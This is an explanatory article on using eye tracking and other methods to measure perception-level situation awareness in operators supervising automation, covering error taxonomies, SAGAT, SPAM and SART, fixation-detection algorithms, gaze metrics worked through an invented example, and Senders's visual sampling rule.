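# Eye-tracking and attention measures of perception-level situation awareness

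## What perception-level situation awareness is

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on in a system: perceiving its elements, understanding them and projecting what comes next. The term comes from aviation, and researchers now apply it wherever people have to track a changing process, from operating theatres to motorways. It is most directly relevant to people who supervise automated systems, such as an airline pilot with the autopilot engaged or an engineer overseeing AI agents as they run experiments. These supervisors watch a display for long stretches, act rarely and must notice when something changes. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) uses a quotation from the psychologist Christopher Wickens to point out that even as automation does more and the operator acts less, the operator still has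 to understand the state of the system in case it goes wrong.

Perception-level situation awareness, the first part of this, is whether the supervisor has taken in the information that matters at that moment. Pilots and accident investigators call a failure at this level poor monitoring. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, a study of airline incident reports, counts it as a monitoring error when a crew does not properly follow or double-check such things as the aircraft's path and its automation. It also cites a finding that inadequate monitoring, or a failure to challenge a colleague's mistake, played a part in 84% of 37 accidents caused by flight crews.

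### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 described situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. The "volume" means that people only need to know about what is near enough, and will happen soon enough, to affect the task.

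The main things an air traffic controller must perceive about each aircraft on a radar screen are its callsign, position and heading, according to *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a controller reads these, along with the altitude, for two aircraft. This is Level 1, perception. At Level 2, comprehension, the controller understands that the two are at the same height on converging tracks, and that one of them should have started climbing by now but hasn't. At Level 3, projection, the controller foresees that they will pass too close to each other in about two minutes unless one turns.

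The first level is measured separately because the other two depend on it. A controller who never registered the second aircraft's altitude cannot recognise the conflict or foresee it. Someone can, however, read every value correctly and still not understand what the values mean together. An experienced operator can partly compensate for an unseen value by inferring it from an older one, much as a driver assumes that the car behind is still there. This works only while the system behaves as expected, so it is little help to a supervisor whose main job is to notice when it stops doing so.

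### How perception fails

In the best-known attempt to count such failures, Debra Jones and Endsley in 1996 sorted errors in aviation incidents by level. According to Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, they used 143 incidents from January 1986 to May 1992 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and controllers confidentially report problems. About 76% of the awareness errors were errors of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection.

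Jones and Endsley divided the perception errors into five kinds. The first example in the table below comes from an accident that Gawron lists. The others come from *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), which applied the same scheme to German hospital reports.

| Kind of perception error | Share of all awareness errors (Jones and Endsley) | Example |
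|---|---|---|
| Information missing | 13% | An automatic warning failed, and a captain tried to take off with the flaps in the wrong position |
| Hard to see | 11% | A syringe pump displayed the name of the drug in small type, and staff were slow to notice that it did not match the syringe |
| Not looked at | 35% | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 mmHg on arrival |
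| Misperceived | 9% | Someone took a bag of starch solution for saline, because the two looked alike |
| Forgotten | 8% | An anaesthetist who had taken over a patient did not know, or no longer remembered, that the infusion lines held concentrated adrenaline |

Failure to look is by far the most common kind. Jones and Endsley found that when pilots failed to monitor, the most common reason was distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, in which the crew were busy with a landing-gear light while the aircraft slowly lost height. Yiu and colleagues describe two air traffic control accidents that show how different the kinds can be. The controller of Lufthansa flight 527 attended to another aircraft and did not realise how close the Lufthansa flight was to high ground. The controller of Prinair flight 277 attended to the right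 aircraft but believed it was ten miles west of its true position. He gave an instruction that sent it into a mountain, and 19 people died.

It is less certain how far the 76% found in aviation applies to other work. Schulz and colleagues found awareness errors in 163 of their 200 cases. Perception errors appeared in 38.0% of all cases, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12.0%, so perception made up a little under half of the awareness errors. Its share was that high partly because, when one error had led to another, the two experts counted only the more basic one. Their first judgements of an error's level matched in 66.9% of cases, for a kappa of 0.48 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

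Both datasets are also limited because they consist of voluntary reports, and people can't report what they never learn they missed. The counts show which kinds of error were most common among those reported, but not how often supervisors overlook things.

### Four ways of measuring awareness

Incident reports are written after the event, so researchers use four families of methods to test awareness while a person works. The first three question the person. As a rough indication of their popularity, a Google Scholar search by de Winter and colleagues in August 2018 found 1,850 papers for SAGAT, 708 for SART and 367 for SPAM.

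In a freeze probe, the researcher stops the task, hides the display and asks the operator about the situation. The best-known form is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher works out beforehand what an operator in that job needs to know at each level, then asks about it when the simulation is frozen. The score is the share of answers that match the true state of the simulation. Yiu and colleagues ran a simplified version with 28 students and staff from an aviation department, none of them working controllers. In each trial, three aircraft moved across a radar screen for five seconds before the simulation froze. In the easiest task, participants then saw the position of one aircraft and picked its callsign from four choices. They were right in 649 of 700 trials. Other tasks asked where a named aircraft had last been and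 which way it was heading. These trials were much shorter and simpler than a controller's shift, and participants could be certain that a question would follow. The method can also be used with people who only watch. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, questioned 20 controllers who viewed re-creations of real control errors without directing any traffic. The technique is largely confined to simulators because nobody can freeze live traffic. Its validity is also disputed. Endsley (2021) defends it in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, while de Winter and colleagues object, among other things, that it relies on memory.

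In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the display stays in view and the operator answers questions while working. Usually the operator first accepts a call, and the delay before accepting serves as a sign of workload. They then hear the question, and the time they take to answer it is the measure of awareness. Someone who already knows the answer should give it at once, someone who knows where to find it should need a moment, and someone who has lost track should have to search. One clear weakness of SPAM as a test of perception is that the operator may look at the relevant instrument only because of the question. A correct answer therefore does not prove that they had taken in the value beforehand, and only the speed of the reply is evidence of that. Yiu and colleagues add that the questions are an extra task and may distract operators from their main one.

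Self-ratings are easier to collect. In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, operators rate how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had to supply (S) and how well they understood what was going on (U). The score is U − (D − S). SART needs no simulator or list of correct answers, and people can fill in the form after real work. The score is closer to a measure of confidence than of awareness, because people cannot lower their ratings for something they do not know they missed. The Prinair controller, who was sure of a position that was wrong by ten miles, would have had no reason to give himself a low rating. When someone is supervising automation, a display with little activity also lowers D, which raises the score whether or not the person has noticed anything.

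Process measures record what a person does to gather information and infer awareness from that, without asking the person questions. Gaze is the most studied of them. De Winter and colleagues point out that an eye tracker runs continuously, interrupts nobody and does not require the operator to recall anything. Its use for studying situation awareness varies by industry. In *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, a systematic review from 2021, 39% of the aviation studies dealt with situation awareness, compared with 16% of the maritime studies and 10% of the construction studies. The drawback of gaze measures is that awareness has to be inferred. SAGAT includes a question about the aircraft's altitude, whereas a gaze record shows only that the eyes pointed at where the altitude was displayed.

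### Why gaze is a candidate at all

The inference has a basis in how the eye works. Sharp vision comes from the fovea, a pit in the retina dense with light receptors, and covers only about the central two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Yiu and colleagues seated their participants about 83 centimetres from a 27-inch monitor, where two degrees is a patch about three centimetres across, well under one per cent of the screen's area. Outside that patch, detail falls away quickly. A person can notice movement or a flashing light from the corner of the eye, but to read a small number they have to look at it or very near it. People therefore move their eyes toward whichever part of the scene is likely to give the most information, and a camera can record the sequence of those movements.

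Gaze is better evidence against perception than for it. A person whose eyes never went near a small printed value almost certainly did not read it, but one who looked at it may still not have taken it in. Of the five kinds of perception error, a gaze record is therefore most useful for detecting failure to look, which makes up a little under half of the perception errors in Jones and Endsley's count. It is less useful for the others, because missing information gives a person nothing to look at, and someone who misreads or forgets a value may have looked straight at it. Jones and Endsley also worked from written accounts, with no record of where the pilots' eyes had been, so some of the cases they counted as failure to look may have been looked-but-failed-to-see errors, in which a person misses something although their eyes were directed at it.

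Researchers usually infer perception from gaze by relying on the eye-mind hypothesis, which de Winter and colleagues trace to a 1980 theory of reading by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. In Just and Carpenter's strict version, a reader's eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it, with no appreciable lag, so the time spent looking at a word measures the time spent processing it. De Winter and colleagues use a looser version, in which gaze direction strongly correlates with cognitive activity. Reading suits both versions because a reader who stops processing the words soon stops following the text. A supervisor, however, can look at a steady dial for minutes while thinking about something else, and nothing in the task will reveal this until the dial moves. For supervision, the hypothesis is therefore an assumption that has to be tested against what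 people detect and what they miss.

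## How eye movements become measurements

Eye-tracking software uses camera images to work out where on the display the eye is pointing, then sorts the resulting points into pauses and jumps. An analyst divides the display into regions and counts what falls in each. Every step involves choices, so two laboratories can get different results from the same recording.

### From camera to gaze point

Most trackers film the eye while shining infrared light at it. The light makes a small, bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image while the reflection stays almost where it was, so the distance and direction between them indicate where the eye is pointing. When the head shifts slightly, the pupil and reflection move together, so the distance between them changes much less.

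Eye movements can be recorded with simple equipment. For *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues fitted a Boeing 737 simulator with one camera and two infrared emitters, which recorded a pilot's gaze 60 times a second. Laboratory trackers are faster. For *Identification of fixations and saccades in eye-tracking data using adaptive threshold-based methods*, Orioma, Krivan and colleagues (2025) recorded gaze 1,000 times a second while participants kept their heads on a chin rest.

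The software must convert the distance between pupil and reflection into a position on the screen, and the conversion differs from person to person because eyes differ in shape. During calibration, the person looks at dots at known positions, often nine, and the software fits an equation to the results. A common form is x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v², where x is the horizontal position on the screen, u and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from reflection to pupil, and the six constants come from calibration. A second equation gives the vertical position, y. Each camera frame then yields a gaze point, which consists of x, y and a time. During validation, the person looks at dots again and the software measures how far the gaze points fall from them. Zaal and colleagues calibrated their tracker once before the study rather than for each pilot, which is convenient in a busy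 training centre but may leave individual differences uncorrected.

### Finding the fixations

An eye tracker that takes 60 samples a second records 1,200 gaze points in twenty seconds. It records most of them during fixations, pauses in which the eye takes in detail. The rest come from saccades, the fast jumps between fixations, when people take in little or nothing. In *Identifying Fixations and Saccades in Eye-Tracking Protocols*, Salvucci and Goldberg (2000) write that fixations rarely last less than 100 milliseconds and often last 200 to 400, and that the eye typically moves at under 100 degrees per second during a fixation and over 300 during a saccade. They also describe the two standard ways of separating fixations from saccades.

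The velocity-threshold method (I-VT) relies on speed:

1. Compute the speed between each gaze point and the next, v = √[(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)²] / (t₂ − t₁), in degrees per second.
2. Label the point "fixation" if v is below the threshold and "saccade" otherwise.
3. Join each unbroken run of fixation points into one fixation.
4. Record its average position, start time and duration.

The dispersion-threshold method (I-DT) relies on how tightly the points cluster:

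1. Take a window of points just long enough to cover the minimum duration of a fixation.
2. Compute their spread, D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y).
3. If D is above the threshold, drop the first point and try again from the next.
4. Otherwise, keep adding points until D exceeds the threshold, record the points before that as one fixation, and start again after them.

Salvucci and Goldberg mention 20 degrees per second as a velocity threshold that earlier researchers had used. They suggest a dispersion threshold of half a degree to one degree, with a minimum duration of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

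The speed threshold affects the number of fixations counted because a single fast sample can split one fixation in two. Suppose successive speeds are 8, 12, 40, 10, 9, 250, 310, 11 and 7 degrees per second. A threshold of 30 gives three fixations, because the 40 splits the first pause, while a threshold of 100 gives two. In *Measuring Teachers' Visual Expertise Using the Gaze Relational Index*, Kosel, Mooseder and colleagues (2023) measured this effect over 20 minutes of teaching. They recorded two novice and two experienced teachers with eye-tracking glasses, then analysed the same data with both thresholds, which are presets in the manufacturer's software.

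| Threshold | Fixations, novices | Fixations, experienced | Mean duration, novices | Mean duration, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°/s | 3,991.5 | 4,319.5 | 156 ms | 126 ms |
| 100°/s | 2,569.5 | 3,981.5 | 326 ms | 187 ms |

The experienced teachers made 8% more fixations than the novices at the lower threshold and 55% more at the higher one. One experienced teacher and one novice also swapped ranks on an index that combines fixation count and duration. A sample of four is too small to establish anything about teachers, but it shows that a difference between groups can depend heavily on a software setting. Kosel and colleagues recommend the higher threshold for eye-tracking glasses because head movements add to the measured speed of the eye.

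Noise has a similar effect. At 1,000 samples a second, a random error of 0.05 degrees between one sample and the next looks like a speed of 50 degrees per second. When Orioma and colleagues added random error to their recordings without changing the velocity threshold, the median fixation fell from 619 milliseconds to 1 once the error reached a standard deviation of five pixels. The dispersion method was less affected when they readjusted its threshold for each level of noise, but its median fixation still grew from 318 to 431 milliseconds at the highest level, because it absorbed short saccades into the fixations around them. Blignaut and Beelders, in *The effect of fixational eye movements on fixation identification*, found that the best dispersion threshold also depends on how steadily a person holds their gaze, which varied considerably among the 31 people they tested.

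Merging fixations separated by very small saccades and discarding very short fixations removes much of the disagreement between methods. Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, ran seven algorithms on recordings of eight people looking at photographs. The algorithms' average agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.93 after the team merged fixations separated by saccades smaller than one degree, then discarded fixations shorter than 60 milliseconds. This worked only for reasonably clean data, and six of the seven algorithms still failed on very noisy recordings. Kosel and colleagues, by contrast, found that merging fixations made almost no difference, probably because they merged only those within half a degree and 75 milliseconds of each other, and few qualified.

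Papers should therefore always report these settings, but they often don't. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, found that nine clearly identified their algorithm and only seven gave all the numerical thresholds. Readers of the other studies cannot tell whether a difference in fixation counts comes from the participants or the software.

When a log scrolls, the reader's eyes follow the words smoothly, and *Optimizing Fixation Filters for Eye-Tracking on Small Screens* warns that fixation algorithms may discard much of this movement. Someone who reads a log as it scrolls could then appear to have barely looked at it.

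### Ten visits to three instruments

Next, the analyst assigns gaze to areas of interest, the regions of the display they want to compare. In the invented record below, someone supervises an aircraft for 20 seconds using three instruments, which show its speed, altitude and autopilot mode. Each instrument is one area of interest, and a visit lasts from when the eyes arrive until they leave. After the tenth visit, the person looks down at a notepad. The autopilot changes mode twice, at 3.0 and 9.0 seconds.

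| Visit | Instrument | Start (s) | End (s) | Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 2 | Altitude | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 3 | Speed | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 4 | Mode | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 5 | Speed | 4.8 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 6 | Altitude | 6.7 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 7 | Mode | 8.0 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 8 | Speed | 8.5 | 11.5 | 6 |
| 9 | Altitude | 11.6 | 12.8 | 4 |
| 10 | Speed | 12.9 | 17.5 | 8 |

Dwell time is the time spent looking at an area, summed here across all visits. For simplicity, the calculations ignore the tiny saccades within a visit.

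| Measure | Formula | Speed | Altitude | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations on the area | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Mean fixation duration | Dwell time ÷ fixation count | 0.50 s | 0.30 s | 0.25 s |
| Percent dwell time | 100 × dwell time ÷ length of record | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Time to first fixation | Start of first fixation − start of record | 0.0 s | 1.3 s | 4.0 s |
| Mean interval between visits | Average of (start of next visit − end of this one) | 1.38 s | 4.25 s | 3.40 s |

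Researchers usually treat fixation count and percent dwell time as signs of how much attention an area received. Percent dwell time is safer, because splitting a fixation in half doubles the count but hardly changes the total time. Zaal and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the time during which the line of gaze crossed an area, without first identifying fixations. With this method, however, a saccade passing over an instrument can register as a very short visit. Salvucci and Goldberg's area-based method sets a minimum duration to exclude such visits.

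Mean fixation duration is supposed to reflect how long the person needs to take in what they are looking at. Time to first fixation shows how soon the person looked at an area, either because it was prominent or because it was a priority for them. The interval between visits to an instrument, which Zaal and colleagues call neglect latency, indicates how out of date the person's knowledge of it may be. This interval matters most for values that change quickly.

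An event-triggered fixation is a look at the relevant area after something has happened there. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) gives the example of whether a pilot looked at the displayed mode after the autothrottle switched to HOLD and stopped managing the aircraft's speed. The delay is the time between the event and the start of the next fixation on that area. In the invented record, the first mode change has a delay of 1.0 second, and the second has no delay value because the person never looked at the mode again. The analyst also needs to set a time limit, since a look a minute after the event may be too late to be useful. The sampling score extends this idea to a series of events.

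The remaining measures describe the scan pattern, the order in which the person visits the areas. A transition matrix gives the probability that a move from area i goes to area j: pᵢⱼ = (moves from i to j) ÷ (all moves from i). The ten visits contain nine moves.

| From | To speed | To altitude | To mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | – | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Altitude | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
| Mode | 1 | 0 | – |

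If the person kept moving between instruments with these probabilities, each instrument would eventually receive a stable share of the visits. These shares, written π, satisfy πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢpᵢⱼ. Here they are 4/9 for speed, 3/9 for altitude and 2/9 for mode. The mode display would receive 22% of the visits but took up only 5% of the time, because visits to it were short.

Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Stationary entropy, Hₛ = −Σᵢ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ, shows how evenly the visits are spread. It is 1.53 bits here, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three equally visited areas. Transition entropy, Hₜ = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ, shows how hard it is to guess the next area from the current one. The speed row contributes 4/9 × 0.81 and the altitude row 3/9 × 0.92. The mode row contributes nothing because the person always went from mode to speed.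 The total is 0.67 bits, out of a maximum of 1 when there are two possible next areas.

Transition entropies from different studies are often not comparable. Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, built their matrix from fixations, so two consecutive fixations in the same window counted as a transition. Counted that way, the invented record has a transition entropy of 0.92 bits, and the maximum is 1.58 bits. The formula also assumes that the next area depends only on the current one. A supervisor who endlessly repeats the cycle speed, altitude, mode, altitude follows a perfectly regular routine, yet its transition entropy is 0.5 bits, because the matrix does not record whether the person reached altitude from speed or from mode.

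### Spatial error, lost data and the size of an area

All these numbers depend on assigning gaze to the right area. A tracker's inaccuracy is the angle between where the person was looking and where the tracker placed the gaze. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, put it at about half a degree for the usual video-based laboratory trackers. It can be much larger for eye-tracking glasses, for which the paper cites manufacturers' figures of 1.8 degrees for one model and 4.6 degrees for another.

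The distance an angle covers on the screen is the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 65 centimetres, one degree covers 65 × tan 1°, or about 1.1 centimetres. Lines of code in an ordinary editor are about half a centimetre apart, so an error of one degree shifts the recorded fixation by about two lines, and an error of half a degree shifts it by about one. On an instrument panel, the same error can cause a look at one small readout to be recorded on the readout next to it.

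Such errors most distort the measurements for areas that people seldom look at. Suppose the mode display sits just above the speed display, and a tenth of the dwell time on speed is wrongly assigned to mode. Speed's share of dwell time falls from 60% to 54%, a small change, but mode's share rises from 5% to 11%, more than double its true value. If some of the misplaced fixations also fall after 9.0 seconds, as they could, the analyst would conclude that the person had looked at the second mode change.

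The error also varies during a session. Niehorster and colleagues list several causes of drift, including head movement and glasses that slip down the nose. In many trackers, a change in pupil size also produces a false shift in the recorded gaze. Pupils widen with mental effort as well as in dim light, so the error may change as the work becomes harder. Repeating the validation during and after the task measures the drift. Mouse clicks offer a rougher check, because people tend to look at what they click.

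For ordinary text, software can sometimes correct vertical drift in the recorded fixations. One method in *Algorithms for the automated correction of vertical drift in eye-tracking data* links fixations that move forwards along a line into sequences, then merges the sequences until there is one for each line of text. This relies on people reading in lines, so it is less suitable for code, where a reader may jump from a variable to its definition thirty lines above.

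An eye tracker can also be imprecise, meaning that the gaze points it records scatter even when the eye is still. Researchers usually measure this scatter as the root mean square of the distances between successive samples. Scatter mostly averages out over a fixation, so it has less effect than inaccuracy on which area a fixation falls in. It does more harm earlier, when the algorithm identifies fixations.

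Trackers also lose data. Blinks alone can account for up to about 10% of a recording, according to Niehorster and colleagues, who give two ways to calculate the loss. The first divides the number of invalid samples by the number received. The second is 1 − valid samples ÷ (duration × sampling rate), which also counts samples that never arrived. If a 60-hertz tracker delivers 1,100 samples in 20 seconds and 20 of them are invalid, the loss is 1.8% by the first formula and 10% by the second.

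It also matters whose data goes missing, and when. Peters and colleagues obtained complete recordings from only two of the four people who used their display for supervising unmanned vehicles. The other two had squinted and leaned towards the screen because the text was too small, so the tracker failed for the people who had most trouble reading the display. Lost samples can also break one fixation into several, and a gap of half a second can hide a whole glance. Before concluding that someone never looked at a warning, an analyst should check that the tracker was working throughout the relevant period.

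Enlarging the areas of interest is one way to allow for spatial error. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends a margin around each object at least as wide as the tracker's inaccuracy, and cites a minimum size of 1 to 1.5 degrees even for accurate trackers. At a viewing distance of 65 centimetres, 1.5 degrees covers about three lines of code. The paper describes a stricter proposal, 3.2 degrees to capture 80% of fixations, as too pessimistic because people tend to look near the middle of objects.

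On a sparse display, where objects are far apart, large areas of interest do little harm. On a dense display, neighbouring items interfere with each other in peripheral vision, so people have to look close to an item to identify it. The areas then need to be small to separate the items, but large enough to allow for the tracker's error. Joining fixations less than a degree apart adds to the difficulty because it can merge separate looks at neighbouring lines into one.

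The most dependable solution is to space the items further apart before recording. Otherwise the researcher can ask a coarser question, such as whether a programmer looked at a function rather than a particular line. Niehorster and colleagues describe a study of eye contact in which the glasses were off by 1.73 to 3.37 degrees, so the researchers counted a look anywhere on the partner's face. Coarser areas also give less detail. Zaal and colleagues treated the whole primary flight display as one area, so they could not tell from a look whether the pilot had read the speed, altitude or autopilot mode. Whatever size the analyst chooses, they can rerun the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas to check whether the conclusion depends on it.

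### Why the same number can mean different things

Even an accurate measurement can be hard to interpret. In the invented record, the average fixation on the speed display lengthens from 0.40 seconds in the first visit to 0.58 seconds in the last. The person may be studying the display closely. Mumaw and Billman describe a measure that treats fixations longer than 240 milliseconds as a sign of deeper processing. The person may instead be struggling to read or understand the display. They may also be inexperienced, since some studies suggest that skilled pilots extract what they need more quickly. Or they may be thinking about something else, perhaps a radio message. For someone supervising automation, close study and distraction are nearly opposites, and fixation duration alone does not distinguish them.

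Other gaze measures are also ambiguous. A high percent dwell time can mean that an instrument is important or that it is badly designed. Low transition entropy can come from a disciplined routine or from someone stuck going back and forth between two displays. Researchers need evidence beyond the gaze data, such as what the operator said and did, to choose between these explanations.

Averages also discard timing. Percent dwell time shows that the person spent 5% of the record on the mode display, but not whether this was before or after the mode changed. The mean interval between visits is even more misleading. It is 3.40 seconds for the mode display, shorter than for altitude, which suggests the person was checking the mode display reasonably often. But the formula includes only intervals that ended with a return. The person looked away from the mode display at 8.4 seconds and did not look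 at it again, so the average excludes the 11.6-second gap that followed, the longest in the record.

If the second mode change had come at 7.9 seconds instead of 9.0, the person would have looked at the display a tenth of a second after the change. The figures in the table of measures, the transition matrix and both entropies would not have changed.

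## What an operator should be looking at, and how often

To say that 5% of the time is too little to spend looking at the mode display, we need to know how much is enough. Researchers have based that standard on the habits of skilled operators, on task analysis and on mathematical models of how quickly knowledge of a display goes out of date. These sources can disagree, so the choice between them can determine whether an operator who missed an event is judged careless or justified in looking elsewhere.

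### Where skilled pilots look

In the earliest large study, *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) filmed the eyes of 40 skilled US Air Force pilots using a mirror on the instrument panel. Each pilot made two landing approaches on a controller's instructions, under a hood that hid everything except the instruments. They averaged 93 fixations a minute. They spent 49% of their time looking at the directional gyro, which shows the heading, 19% at the gyro horizon, which shows whether the aircraft is level, and 17% at the airspeed indicator. A look at the directional gyro lasted 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 0.36 seconds for the turn and bank indicator.

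In a well-known 1950 paper, the same three researchers took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance, and the length of each look as a measure of how hard it was to read, according to *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021). Designers later used the results to put the most-viewed instruments in the middle of the panel.

The average scan of good pilots is a weak standard, however. The psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that pilots may have looked most at the directional gyro because its pointer moved fastest, not because it mattered most. The 1950 data cannot settle this because nobody recorded what the instruments were showing. Fitts and colleagues also note that a safety pilot was on board, which may have led some pilots to check the altimeter less than they would have in real bad weather. A standard based on their scans could therefore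 include too few altimeter checks.

Fixation rates also varied among skilled pilots, from 59 to 125 a minute among the ten who had flown the most approaches of this kind. The rate was not significantly related to total flying hours or to experience of these approaches. But Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Pilots’ visual scanning behaviors during an instrument landing system approach*, later found that less expert pilots made more fixations and dwelt less on the airspeed after turning off the autopilot. The finding doesn't show whether the less expert pilots' way of looking caused them to miss anything.

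### Working back from the task

Task analysis starts with what the operator has to detect and how long they have to detect it. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots watching for other aircraft to look at one part of the sky for at least a second, move their gaze by no more than 10 degrees and repeat. It also tells them to spend no more than four or five seconds looking at the instruments for every 16 seconds spent looking outside.

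*Scanning for Visual Traffic* (Colvin, Dodhia and colleagues) compared this advice with where pilots looked in a flight training device. The preliminary results cover two experienced pilots. One spent 61% of the time looking outside and the other 31%, and neither consistently followed a single pattern.

The study used a hypothetical collision to test whether these scans were good enough. A light aircraft flying at 140 knots is on course to hit a large one flying at 200 knots, at a right angle. When they are 6.1 miles apart, roughly the distance at which a pilot could reliably spot the large aircraft, they are 90 seconds from impact. The pilot needs about 12 seconds to react after seeing it, so he or she must look at that part of the sky at least once every 78 seconds.

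The large aircraft would appear in the right side window. On average, one pilot looked away from that window for 24.5 seconds at a time and the other for 48.5, so both would usually have seen the aircraft in time. But their longest gaps were 80 and 120 seconds, and a gap of either length at the wrong moment would have ended in a collision. The standard therefore has to apply to the longest gap as well as the average. It also varies across the sky, because head-on aircraft close faster and leave less time to spot them.

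This kind of standard is only as good as the list of events it is based on. The 78 seconds would be too long for an aircraft that is faster or harder to see.

### Senders's sampling rule

In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders tried to derive a standard from the display itself for how often operators should look at it. He reasoned that they need to look at a fast-moving pointer more often than a slow one, and that he could calculate how often using the mathematics of signals.

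The bandwidth of a signal, W, is the highest frequency it contains, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Over a period of T seconds, one can describe the signal as a sum of waves that complete one, two, three and so on, up to WT cycles in that time. Each wave has two unknowns, its size and its timing, so there are 2WT unknowns. With each look, the observer learns where the pointer is at one moment, which supplies one equation. The observer therefore needs about 2WT looks to work out the whole movement, or 2W looks a second. This is the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which engineers use to decide how often to sample a sound or a radio signal.

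Someone who looks less often can badly misjudge how fast a pointer is moving. Suppose a pointer swings back and forth at 0.48 Hz, about once every two seconds, and the observer looks at it exactly every two seconds. The observer sees it at almost the same point in its swing each time. The readings are identical to those from a pointer moving at 0.02 Hz, which takes 50 seconds per cycle, so the observer would think the pointer was barely moving.

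Senders tested people on six dials. The slowest had a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz and the fastest 0.48 Hz, with the other four at 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32 Hz. By his rule, the slowest dial needs 0.06 looks a second, or one every 17 seconds, and the fastest needs 0.96, or about one a second. The six bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz, so the whole panel needs 2.4 looks a second. That leaves about 0.42 seconds for each look, including the time to move the eyes.

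The rule also gives a test for overload. If each look at a dial takes D seconds, the dial takes up a fraction 2WD of the observer's time, and the fractions for all the dials must not add up to more than 1. At 0.3 seconds a look, the six dials take up 72% of the time, which leaves room for a seventh with a bandwidth of up to about 0.47 Hz. At 0.5 seconds a look, the six would take up 120%, so no observer could keep up.

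Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, add that D should depend on how precisely the observer has to read the dial. Their formula is D = K log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the size of the signal's movements, E is the error the observer can tolerate, and K and C are constants. Halving the tolerable error adds K seconds to every look. This is consistent with what Fitts and colleagues saw. As their pilots neared the runway on the second approach and had to hold their heading more precisely, the average look at the directional gyro lengthened from 0.85 to 1.01 seconds.

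The derivation assumes that the observer wants to know the pointer's position at every moment. Senders and colleagues acknowledge that most operators are instead "check-reading", which means they only want to know whether a value has left its acceptable range. In that case, the number of looks should be proportional to bandwidth only if every signal varies by the same amount and has equally wide limits. A fast pointer that never comes near its limit needs few looks. The rule also assumes that the observer remembers each reading perfectly and that the signals are unrelated, but on a real aircraft, a glance at vertical speed also gives some information about altitude.

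### How people watched the six dials

Senders's first published test, with four dials and five participants, matched the rule well. The number of looks a second was 2.44W + 0.05. With six dials and again five participants, it was 0.61W + 0.18. The relationship was still almost perfectly linear, but the slope was less than a third of what the rule required.

In 2018, Eisma and two colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. Their looks followed 0.64W + 0.20, very close to Senders's result. The last column of the table comes from that equation.

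| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks a second by the 2W rule | Looks a second in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| All six | 2.40 | 1.97 |

The replication confirmed Senders's data but not his rule. People looked more at faster dials, but they looked at the slowest dial almost four times as often as the rule required and at the fastest about half as often as it required. Their looks also lasted longer on faster dials, from about 0.39 seconds on the slowest to 0.59 on the fastest. One reason they didn't follow the rule is that, with looks of that length, it would have required about 1.25 seconds of looking in every second.

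This does not explain why the four-dial test came out so differently. Its bandwidths also added up to 1.20 Hz, so the rule required the same 2.4 looks a second. Senders suggested that people forget what the slow dials showed and go back to check them, which leaves less time for the fast ones. The six-dial panel had two very slow dials that the four-dial panel lacked.

The slope also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen and 0.44 when they were towards the edges, where watching them took longer eye movements. The slope changed much less with practice, from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last.

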